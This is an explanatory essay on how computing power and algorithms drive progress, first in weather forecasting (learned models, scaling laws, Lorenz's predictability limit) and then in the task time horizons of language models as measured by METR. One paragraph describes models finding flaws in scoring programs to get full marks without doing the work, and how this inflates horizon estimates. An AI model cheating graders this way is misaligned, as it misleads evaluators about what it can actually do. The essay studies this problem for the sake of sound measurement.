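When hardware and algorithms improve together and each makes the other more useful, a regression cannot separate their effects. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a modern chess program, running on a personal computer from 1994, would have played at Garry Kasparov's level. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do that. Better algorithms therefore made an enormous difference, although causes other than computing power account for only 12% of the variation in the chess regression. Old programs also play far better on new machines.

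In the early 1980s, ECMWF's forecasts were much worse for the Southern Hemisphere, which is mostly ocean and has few weather stations, than for the Northern Hemisphere. By about 2000 the gap had almost closed. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet credit a new method of data assimilation that made much better use of satellite measurements. Data assimilation combines observations with a recent forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Because the same computer ran the same model for both hemispheres, faster hardware alone can't explain why the south caught up.

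Hardware still played a part, because the new method runs the model repeatedly to find the starting state that best fits several hours of observations, and an older computer could not have done this in time. The gain of a third of a degree is therefore best credited to ten times the computing together with the satellites, methods and research that accompanied it. Computing alone would probably have produced a smaller gain.

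### Which part of a forecast has to wait

Weather services have two main uses for a faster computer, which depend on different properties of the hardware. The first is to run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, whose spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. An ensemble can take 50 to 100 times as much computation as a single forecast, but the runs are independent, so a service can run them side by side on additional processors.

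The other use is a finer grid, which generally needs shorter time steps because air crosses a smaller box sooner. A forecast then takes more steps, and extra processors can't reduce their number because each step depends on the one before. ECMWF's 9 km model advances 7.5 minutes at a time and takes 1,920 steps to reach day ten. If the time step shrank in proportion to the grid spacing, a 1 km model would take about 17,000. Thompson and colleagues report an estimate that a model with 1 km spacing, 200 vertical levels and 100 variables would need 2,000 times the computing power.

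### Learned models moved the cost into training

Since 2022, neural networks have been able to make the same forecasts with much less computation. Most of them learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining old observations with a modern physics-based model. A typical network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and learns to predict the state six hours later. It then uses its own prediction as the next input, so a ten-day forecast requires 40 passes through the network instead of 1,920 time steps.

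Machine-learning weather models do nearly all their computation during training. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, trained for about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips. It then took under a minute on a single chip to make ten-day forecasts that were more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts on about 90% of the measures tested.

Training has since become cheaper too. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, trained a fairly standard transformer with 204 million parameters in about six hours on 32 Nvidia A100 chips. It was close to GraphCast in accuracy on most variables, but worse on temperature near the ground. They estimated that training GraphCast had taken about 12 times as many operations. The 192 chip-hours would cost about $450 at the H100 contract price of March 2026. The finished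 model produced a ten-day forecast in 32 seconds on one A100, and a version with 1.24 billion parameters took 96 seconds.

These results show that the historical trend is a poor guide to other ways of forecasting. According to the regression, a thousandfold cut in computing power should make a three-day forecast a full degree worse. Learned models use about a thousand times less computing power without losing accuracy on most measures. They still depend on the older methods. ECMWF could build ERA5 only because it had spent decades developing physics-based models and data assimilation, and most learned models start each forecast from a state that those methods provide.

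Weather services now use learned models every day. ECMWF began running its own model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July. ECMWF reported gains of up to 20% over its physics-based forecasts on many measures and said that the ensemble version used about a thousandth of the energy. AIFS has a grid of roughly 30 km, compared with 9 km for the physics-based model, so it represents local weather in less detail.

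NOAA introduced a system based on GraphCast in December 2025. It reported that a 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart. The ensemble version extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours, close to the gain that used to take a decade. NOAA also reported that the first version predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than the physics-based model but their strength less well. Both agencies still run their physics-based models. The agencies produced these figures themselves, and the figures summarise many variables, so results may differ for a particular place or kind of storm.

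### Five learned models compared

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, trained five published designs at many sizes on the same ERA5 data and compared their errors on the weather of 2021. The experiments took more than 430,000 GPU-hours. The exponent in the table measures how quickly the loss, a weighted squared error, falls as the amount of training data grows.

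| Model | Developer | Data exponent | Loss left after ten times the data | Share of the chip's rated peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Microsoft | 0.51 | 31% | 37% |
| AIFS | ECMWF | 0.46 | 35% | 1.7% |
| Pangu | Huawei | 0.43 | 37% | 0.33% |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | 0.36 | 44% | 1.0% |
| SFNO | Nvidia | 0.34 | 46% | 0.02% |

These improvements are far larger than those of the general forecasters in the previous section, where ten times the data lowered squared error by about 13%. Part of the difference is that Yu and colleagues measure data by counting every sample a network has processed so far. Their exponent therefore describes how quickly a model improves as its training continues, not how much a tenfold longer weather record would help. The runs were also fairly short, and networks usually improve fastest early in training.

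Yu and colleagues recommend using a fixed amount of compute for longer training rather than larger models. Adding parameters to Pangu helped little until it had processed enough data, and its loss showed no clear relation to compute. The models also ranked differently depending on the variable, with Aurora best at wind near the ground and GraphCast best at temperature.

The last column of the table helps show how useful faster chips would be. GraphCast had the lowest loss for its number of parameters, but it used only about 1% of an H100's rated speed. It passes messages between points on a mesh, and memory bandwidth limits this work far more than arithmetic speed does. Aurora, a transformer, carried out about 36 times as many operations per second. The figures for Pangu and SFNO are low mainly because the chips were waiting for training data from storage. All five percentages understate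 utilisation because the rated peak assumes a shortcut for matrices that are half zeros, but this does not affect the ratio between Aurora and GraphCast.

Yu and colleagues also found that wide, shallow networks did better than narrow, deep ones of the same size. A GraphCast with a single processing step beat a narrower one with 12. They suggest that weather may change almost linearly over six hours, so the network would need little serial computation to predict the change. Most of the serial depth of a ten-day forecast would then come from the 40 passes through the network. Subramanian and colleagues, who trained with more compute, found a slight preference for deeper networks, so the best shape may depend on the compute budget.

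### A scaling law that runs out of weather

To find the best way to use a given amount of compute, Subramanian and colleagues trained models of different sizes until each had used up the same budget, then compared the results. A model that is too small can't learn enough, and one that is too large runs out of budget before it has trained on enough data, so the loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. They repeated this for budgets from 6 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

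To save compute, they trained most models only once. Normally the learning rate has to fall gradually over a run whose length is fixed in advance, so each compute budget needs a new run. Instead, they kept the rate constant and lowered it to zero over the last 5% of each budget. To reach the next budget, they returned to the point just before the rate was lowered and continued training.

With C for compute, the lowest points of the curves followed three power laws:

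best number of parameters ∝ C^0.584

best number of training samples ∝ C^0.431

loss ∝ C^(−0.217)

With ten times the compute, a developer should use a model 3.8 times as large and train it on 2.7 times as many samples. The loss, which is a squared error, then falls by 39%, so the typical error falls by 22%. For language models, the loss falls by about 11%, although the two losses measure different things. Pressure forecasts improved fastest, with exponents of 0.39 to 0.43, and humidity forecasts slowest, at around 0.20. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that humidity varies over shorter distances, which makes it harder to learn, but they did not test this.

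They then trained two models beyond the fitted range, and both did worse than predicted. The larger had 1.24 billion parameters and used 2.25 × 10²¹ operations, which took 64 chips more than three days. A model near the best size for 3 × 10¹⁹ operations had reached a loss of 0.0068. By the power law, 75 times the compute should have lowered this to about 0.0027, but the loss on new data levelled off at around 0.005.

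The loss on the training data did come close to the predicted value, so the model was still learning, but what it learned no longer helped with weather it had not seen. By the end of the run it had processed the training record about 14 times. Standard methods to prevent memorisation narrowed the gap between its performance on training data and on new data, but did not improve the forecasts. Subramanian and colleagues consider the shortage of data the most likely cause, though they can't rule out that better settings would have helped.

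The training record contained about 333,000 hourly states from 1979 to 2016. Weather changes little from one hour to the next, so the record holds less information than the same number of independent states would. A faster chip can process the record sooner, but each year still adds only one year of new observations. Faster hardware could help indirectly by running physics-based simulations to produce artificial weather for training, though the network would also learn the simulations' errors. Finer grids and data from oceans or other parts of the Earth system might also extend the trend.

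### Compute buys less at long range

The scaling laws above describe forecasts of the next six hours. Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026), in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, used the same design and range of budgets but let the models forecast up to ten days ahead for 2018 to 2022. They fitted a separate power law for each forecast length.

More compute reduced the error most at six hours. The exponent of the power law relating error to compute moved towards zero as the forecasts reached further ahead, and was much closer to zero by day ten. Doubling the compute therefore improves the day-ten forecast proportionally less than the six-hour forecast. The power law fitted the results almost perfectly at six hours and worst at around eight days, after which the fit improved again.

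The average over all variables hid large differences among them. For north–south winds near the ground, the relation between error and training data no longer held after about seven and a half days. The error in the height of pressure levels grew faster in the middle of the forecast than at the beginning, while the error in many other variables grew fastest on the first day.

Chaos alone would not produce this drift in the exponent. If every error grew by the same factor each day, a model with half the error at six hours would still have half the error at day ten. But errors stop growing once a forecast is no closer to the truth than a random day from the same season, and from then on all models have similar errors. Training may also contribute, since Kiefer and colleagues used models trained only to predict the next six hours. Their experiment can't separate these causes.

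Training for longer forecasts lowers the error, but partly by blurring the forecasts. If a forecast puts a storm in the wrong place, squared error penalises it twice, once for predicting a storm where there was none and once for missing the real one. A network can reduce the penalty by predicting a weaker, more spread-out storm. When Subramanian and colleagues trained their model on four steps in a row, its average error fell, but its maps lost fine detail. A different loss function kept the detail with little change in average error. A lower error at day ten is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict where storms will be.

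### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better starting measurements can't extend a weather forecast as far as anyone likes, although the formula for the forecast horizon implies that they can. He reasoned that the atmosphere contains motions of every size, and that errors grow faster in small motions than in large ones.

An error in a single cloud can ruin the forecast of that cloud within an hour. The error then spreads to the surrounding group of clouds, later to the storm that contains them, and eventually to the pattern of highs and lows across a continent. A better network of instruments removes errors in smaller features, so the remaining errors start at a smaller scale and take longer to affect larger features. But errors in the smallest features spread so quickly that each refinement of the network extends the forecast by less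 time than the last.

The mathematics depends on how the energy of the motions is spread over different sizes. In one common form of turbulence, energy falls as the −5/3 power of the wavenumber, which is the number of waves that fit into a given distance. The time an error needs to spread from one size to the next then shrinks by a factor of 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, each time the size halves. If the largest step takes a time T, the total is

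T · (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = T / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 T

The sum is finite although it has infinitely many terms. Suppose T is five days. A forecaster who resolves four of these steps can forecast 11.4 days ahead, compared with 13.2 days for eight steps and 13.5 for twelve. Going from eight steps to twelve means halving the grid spacing four times, which takes about 4,000 times the computation and extends the forecast by seven hours. Lorenz used his own estimates for the atmosphere to calculate a limit of about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and about 17 days for the largest patterns.

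The result would be different if small motions carried less energy. When energy falls as the −3 power of the wavenumber, errors take equally long to spread from each size of motion to one twice as large. The total time then has no upper bound, and each halving of the grid spacing extends the forecast by the same amount of time. Aircraft measurements show roughly this steeper slope for motions larger than several hundred kilometres and the −5/3 slope for smaller ones. The finite limit therefore depends on the small motions, which global models represent worst. Lorenz's equations were also highly simplified. His paper explains how a limit can arise without randomness, but its 17-day limit is only a rough estimate.

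### Testing the two-week limit

The usual figure of about two weeks comes mainly from simulations in which researchers run the same model twice from almost identical starting states and see how long the two runs stay similar. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019 using global models with grid spacings of 9 km and 3 km. They put the range of useful forecasts for day-to-day weather outside the tropics at about ten days. Cutting the error in the starting state to a tenth added up to five days, and even a nearly perfect start did not remove the limit. These experiments measure how predictable the model is, so they apply to the real atmosphere only if the model's errors grow at a realistic rate.

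Learned models need much less computing for these experiments, but they may not be suitable for them. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig gave Pangu two starting states that differed by a tiny amount. In a detailed physics-based model, such a difference grows very rapidly at first, as Lorenz's argument predicts. In Pangu it grew slowly, and anyone who trusted the model would have concluded that the atmosphere has no limit of predictability. Pangu uses a grid of about 28 km and steps of several hours, so it can't represent the clouds in which the rapid growth begins.

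In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast to test the limit in another way. They compared a forecast with the actual weather, then worked backwards through the network to find small changes to the starting state that would have improved the forecast. Many rounds of these changes reduced the error at day ten by an average of 86% for forecasts throughout 2020, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. Vonich and Hakim concluded that accurate starting states would allow forecasts well beyond two weeks.

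The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The method requires data on the later weather, so nobody can use it to make a real forecast. It also adjusts a very large number of values, and some of the changes may compensate for GraphCast's mistakes instead of correcting the measurements. To check this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu. Its error fell by at most 21%, with the largest reduction at day four. The changes therefore corrected some errors in ERA5, but most of the improvement was specific to GraphCast. If GraphCast also lacks the rapid growth of small errors that Selz and Craig looked for in Pangu, its 30-day forecasts describe an atmosphere more predictable than the real one.

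## Long tasks performed by language models

A learned weather model uses each prediction as the input for the next, so an early error affects every later prediction. Errors carry forward in a similar way when language models do long tasks, such as writing and testing a program, because each action builds on the results of earlier ones. Even so, the length of the software tasks that language models can complete has doubled every few months since 2019. Chips have improved much more slowly, so cheaper hardware can explain only part of this growth.

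### How small gains in accuracy lengthen a task

Suppose a task consists of equally hard steps. Each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is then p^H. Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the length that succeeds half the time:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a language model completes each step of a task correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake. This is about 69 steps if p is 99%, 693 if p is 99.9% and 6,931 if p is 99.99%. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the achievable task ten times as long, but a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues from this formula that tests made up of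 short tasks can make progress falsely appear to be slowing.

Under the formula, when errors are rare, H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a task ten times as long still requires a tenth of the error rate. The benefit of more compute therefore depends on how quickly it reduces errors. If the error rate fell as slowly as a language model's loss, by about 11% for ten times the compute, the model could handle tasks only 12% longer. Errors may fall much faster than loss, because loss also penalises a model for failing to guess which of several equally good words a writer chose.

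### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to measure how long models can work without a mistake. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs many five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested open Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without writing any reasoning first.

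All but the two smallest models were almost perfect in the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. By the formula, that corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. Larger models kept the total correct for considerably more turns, and the gain did not seem to shrink with size. Since most of the smaller models could already do a single step, the extra parameters must have improved reliability rather than knowledge. Each family has at most four sizes, which is too few to fit a scaling law.

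Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, although the formula assumes that it stays constant. To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so the length of the context was not their main problem. But models made more mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers, and larger models were no less susceptible. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that models trained to predict text tend to continue whatever pattern they see, including a series of mistakes.

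Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons from scratch each turn. Deleting old turns also helped models that don't reason, but only because the task requires nothing from earlier turns except the latest total. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results because the checks used up context and introduced new errors.

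Something similar to self-conditioning may happen in more realistic tasks. The researchers read annotated failures from three benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, but acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

### Reasoning before answering

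A second experiment measured the longest list of words that models could add up with at least 80% accuracy when given the whole list at once. Without reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters failed on lists of more than six words. Models that reasoned first handled far longer lists. The last column applies the per-step formula to these results.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied rate of errors |
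|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | one in about 540 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | one in about 1,700 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | one in about 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | one in about 9,800 |

Each token of reasoning text depends on the tokens before it, so these gains depend partly on latency. Sinha and colleagues tested whether parallel work could replace this serial reasoning. They had Gemma3-12B generate many separate answers, using as many tokens in total as its reasoning would have taken, and chose the most common answer. This helped only slightly, and much less than reasoning did.

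In theory, a fixed-depth network can add a list of numbers in parallel, so the failures without reasoning reflect what these models have learned, not a proven limit. The researchers therefore also tested the models on multiplying a series of 2 × 2 matrices, which theorists believe a fixed-depth network can't do for every length. No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but reasoning helped substantially. Like the five-object task, this task is not inherently serial, because a machine can multiply neighbouring pairs of matrices in parallel.

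All the models in these experiments came out in 2025 or earlier. Evidence about later models comes from longer and more varied tasks, which also involve planning, tools and chances to correct mistakes.

### Measuring tasks in human working time

The best-known measure of this kind is the task time horizon from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are short tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours, and seven are machine learning research problems rated at eight hours.

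Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, which took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is an average (the geometric mean) of the times of people who succeeded, though for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. The researchers then fitted a curve for each model:

probability of success = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

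Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero, so a model has a 50% chance of completing a task whose length equals its horizon.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, of about 110 minutes. The models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. With a factor of five, the slope of the logistic curve, β, is about 0.86, and the curve gives o3 an 80% chance of completing a 22-minute task and a 20% chance of completing one of about nine hours. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the chance of completing a nine-hour task would be only 3%.

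The time a task takes a human is a loose measure of how many chances a model has to fail. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for models, which would flatten the curve of success rate against task length. Models can also recover from some mistakes. There are too few tasks to measure horizons at very high success rates, such as 95%, which many practical uses require.

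### Doubling times and recent values

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling every 207 days on average (95% interval 166 to 240). In January, METR (2026) published a revised task set, Time Horizon 1.1, and new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had measured. The overall trend hardly changed, but growth since 2023 was much faster.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
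|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| 2019 to 2025, revised tasks | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |

The shorter periods contain few models, so their growth rates are less certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR estimated the horizon of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

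To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, evaluators need tasks that it usually fails. METR's suite has few tasks that long, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, was at about six hours, so the horizon for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from slightly shorter to eleven times as long.

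Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite runs out of hard tasks only because METR uses a 50% success threshold, and that progress can still be measured at 80% or 95%. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours. That is within the suite's range, so it is probably a better basis for comparison than the 50% horizon.

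The human completion times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to account for this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon value. However, if METR recruited stronger people for harder tasks, the doubling time could also be wrong.

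Equal ratios of human time may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, which may explain some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024 but can't explain the later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours.

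Scores also depend on how evaluators treat cheating. A model may find a flaw in the scoring program and get full marks without doing the work. Suppose a model honestly completes half of all eight-hour tasks and passes another tenth by cheating. If the evaluator counts the cheated tasks as failures, the horizon is eight hours. If the evaluator counts them as successes, or doesn't detect the cheating, the success rate is 60%, and a curve with a β of 0.86 puts the horizon at about 13 hours.

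METR's next update was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of it. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. They designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

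### Success on real work

Data from inside AI companies give much shorter horizons than METR's benchmark. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those of four to eight hours. Results varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of software.

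Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That implies a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's recent trend. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These 80% values are rough because they are far shorter than the tasks used to calculate them. But Naam also finds a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. He says benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

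Part of the gap arises because METR timed skilled people who were new to each project. On problems in METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes an outsider three hours may therefore take an insider 10 to 36 minutes. The rest of the gap probably reflects less orderly conditions, since models also did worse on METR's tasks when feedback was unclear or when the models had to seek out information.

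### A model of compute and task length

Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, mainly because developers spent more, so it could be responsible for much of the growth in horizons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled this connection with two equations. The first is

Y = F(A · C)

where Y is the horizon, C is training compute and A measures the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, a developer gets the same result with half the compute. F is an unknown function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

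dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) · E^λ

Here E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and b and λ are positive constants. More experiments lead to faster progress, but improvements become harder to find as A grows. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^b. If E grows at a constant percentage rate, this ratio settles at a constant value, and A then grows at λ/b times the rate of E. More compute therefore also leads to better algorithms.

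From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and the total compute used for research and development grew at roughly constant rates. In the model, this means that a given percentage increase in A · C always lengthened the horizon by the same percentage, so F was a power law over this range. If C and E also grow together,

growth rate of horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute would then stretch a doubling time of 7 months to 14.

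As in the long record of weather forecasting, two steady trends don't prove that one causes the other, so Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute. They measured the Llama models' time horizons with METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores using a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

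A power law with a single exponent accounted for 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, across about four orders of magnitude in compute. The largest models fell below the fitted line, perhaps because Llama's developers had trained every size on the same data, which was too little for the largest. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%, but some levelling off remained, and the test covered only two families.

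The exponent was 0.454, so if the algorithms stay the same, ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. With constant spending, it takes 5.8 years for cheaper chips to provide that much more compute. The horizon grew by the same factor in ten months, doubling every 207 days. The full model also includes the benefit of more experiments. Even with that benefit, the horizon would take 2.3 years to double if all research compute grew only through cheaper chips, at 49% a year instead of fivefold.

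### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues forecast the horizon using OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in the press, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In the projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In their forecast, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slow period.

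The levelling off in the two families would make the delays even longer. Allowing for a decline in the benefit of compute raised the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% success from two years to seven.

The forecast's starting trend, a doubling time of about seven months, may already be out of date. METR's revised data show the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. If the horizon's growth is always proportional to that of compute, compute growth must have risen from fivefold a year to at least 13-fold a year. The common estimate for training compute shows no such jump, so something else probably contributed, unless compute for experiments grew much faster than compute for training.

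### Whether AI speeds up research

In the model, compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes human researchers. With OpenAI's staff growing 60% a year, halving compute growth reduced the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so human labour makes little difference. AI labour could make a much bigger difference because it can grow far faster than a company's staff. Whitfill and colleagues say their model would become inaccurate if AI's contribution to research began to sustain rapid progress without more compute.

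Progress at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, may already depend heavily on AI labour. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal research and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that an index of Anthropic's benchmark scores has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

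According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Naam adds that some of the improvement came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

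If METR is right, the proportional rule no longer holds for Anthropic, because the company's progress sped up without a matching increase in the growth of its training compute. But AI labour also runs on accelerators. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent computation a day in October 2026, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000. Cheaper hardware would let labs buy more of this labour, so automation may make research more dependent on chips, even if training compute grows no faster.

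### Reinforcement learning and compute during use

A more specific explanation for the faster growth is reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems, a program checks the results, and training strengthens the choices that led to success. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check answers. It is harder to use when success is difficult to define or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The models' weaker results on judgement in METR's November update fit this pattern.

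Reinforcement learning started with a small share of total training compute, so developers could increase the compute used for it much faster than their overall budgets. This extra growth will end once reinforcement learning takes up a large share. Faster hardware helps because many attempts can run in parallel, but the steps within each attempt must run in order, so the feedback used for training takes longer to arrive on longer tasks.

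Tools may also explain part of the recent improvement. Marcus argues that much of it probably came from code interpreters, automatic checks and the software that organises a model's work, not from larger models. He gives no estimate of their share. The comparisons within the Llama and Qwen families can't settle this, because those models came out before most of the gains from reinforcement learning.

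More compute at the time of use can also lengthen the tasks that models can complete, but with diminishing returns. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models, each with up to $10,000 for computation, tried to shorten the training of a small language model. Human contributors had needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

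METR estimated the budget at which people and a model achieve equal improvements. It ranged from $0 to $3,300, and people gave better value at higher budgets. Cheaper chips would raise this budget by letting a model try more ideas for the same money, but would not improve the ideas. The estimate is uncertain because the cost of human work is based on two interviews and a model's guesses about past work.

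### Notes, checks and second attempts

A long software task only partly tests whether a model has learned long-range temporal structure. The task may take a person many hours, but an agent can write the current state of its work to a file and look it up later, instead of tracking every update and keeping the whole history in its hidden state or context.

Checking has an even larger effect. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and running tests lets it notice 90% of its mistakes and retry those steps once. The failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.109%, and the length of task it completes half the time rises from 69 steps to about 640, even though its success rate on a first attempt is still 99%.

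Better recovery from mistakes seems to explain part of the progress. Kwa and colleagues found that repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from 2023 but only 2 of 32 by the later o1. Cases of giving up too early rose from 8 to 16, although o1's failures came from harder tasks.

METR's tasks are well suited to retrying. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin stresses that software can grade all of them, that none involve other agents, and that very few penalize mistakes. A programmer can correct a faulty file and rerun the test, but a mistaken payment or deleted record may be impossible to undo.

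These tasks also differ from forecasting in the feedback available. An agent that runs tests gets regular corrections, as the observer of the Lorenz system did, but a weather forecaster cannot get corrections from days that haven't happened yet. A longer task time horizon is therefore little reason to expect a longer forecast horizon.
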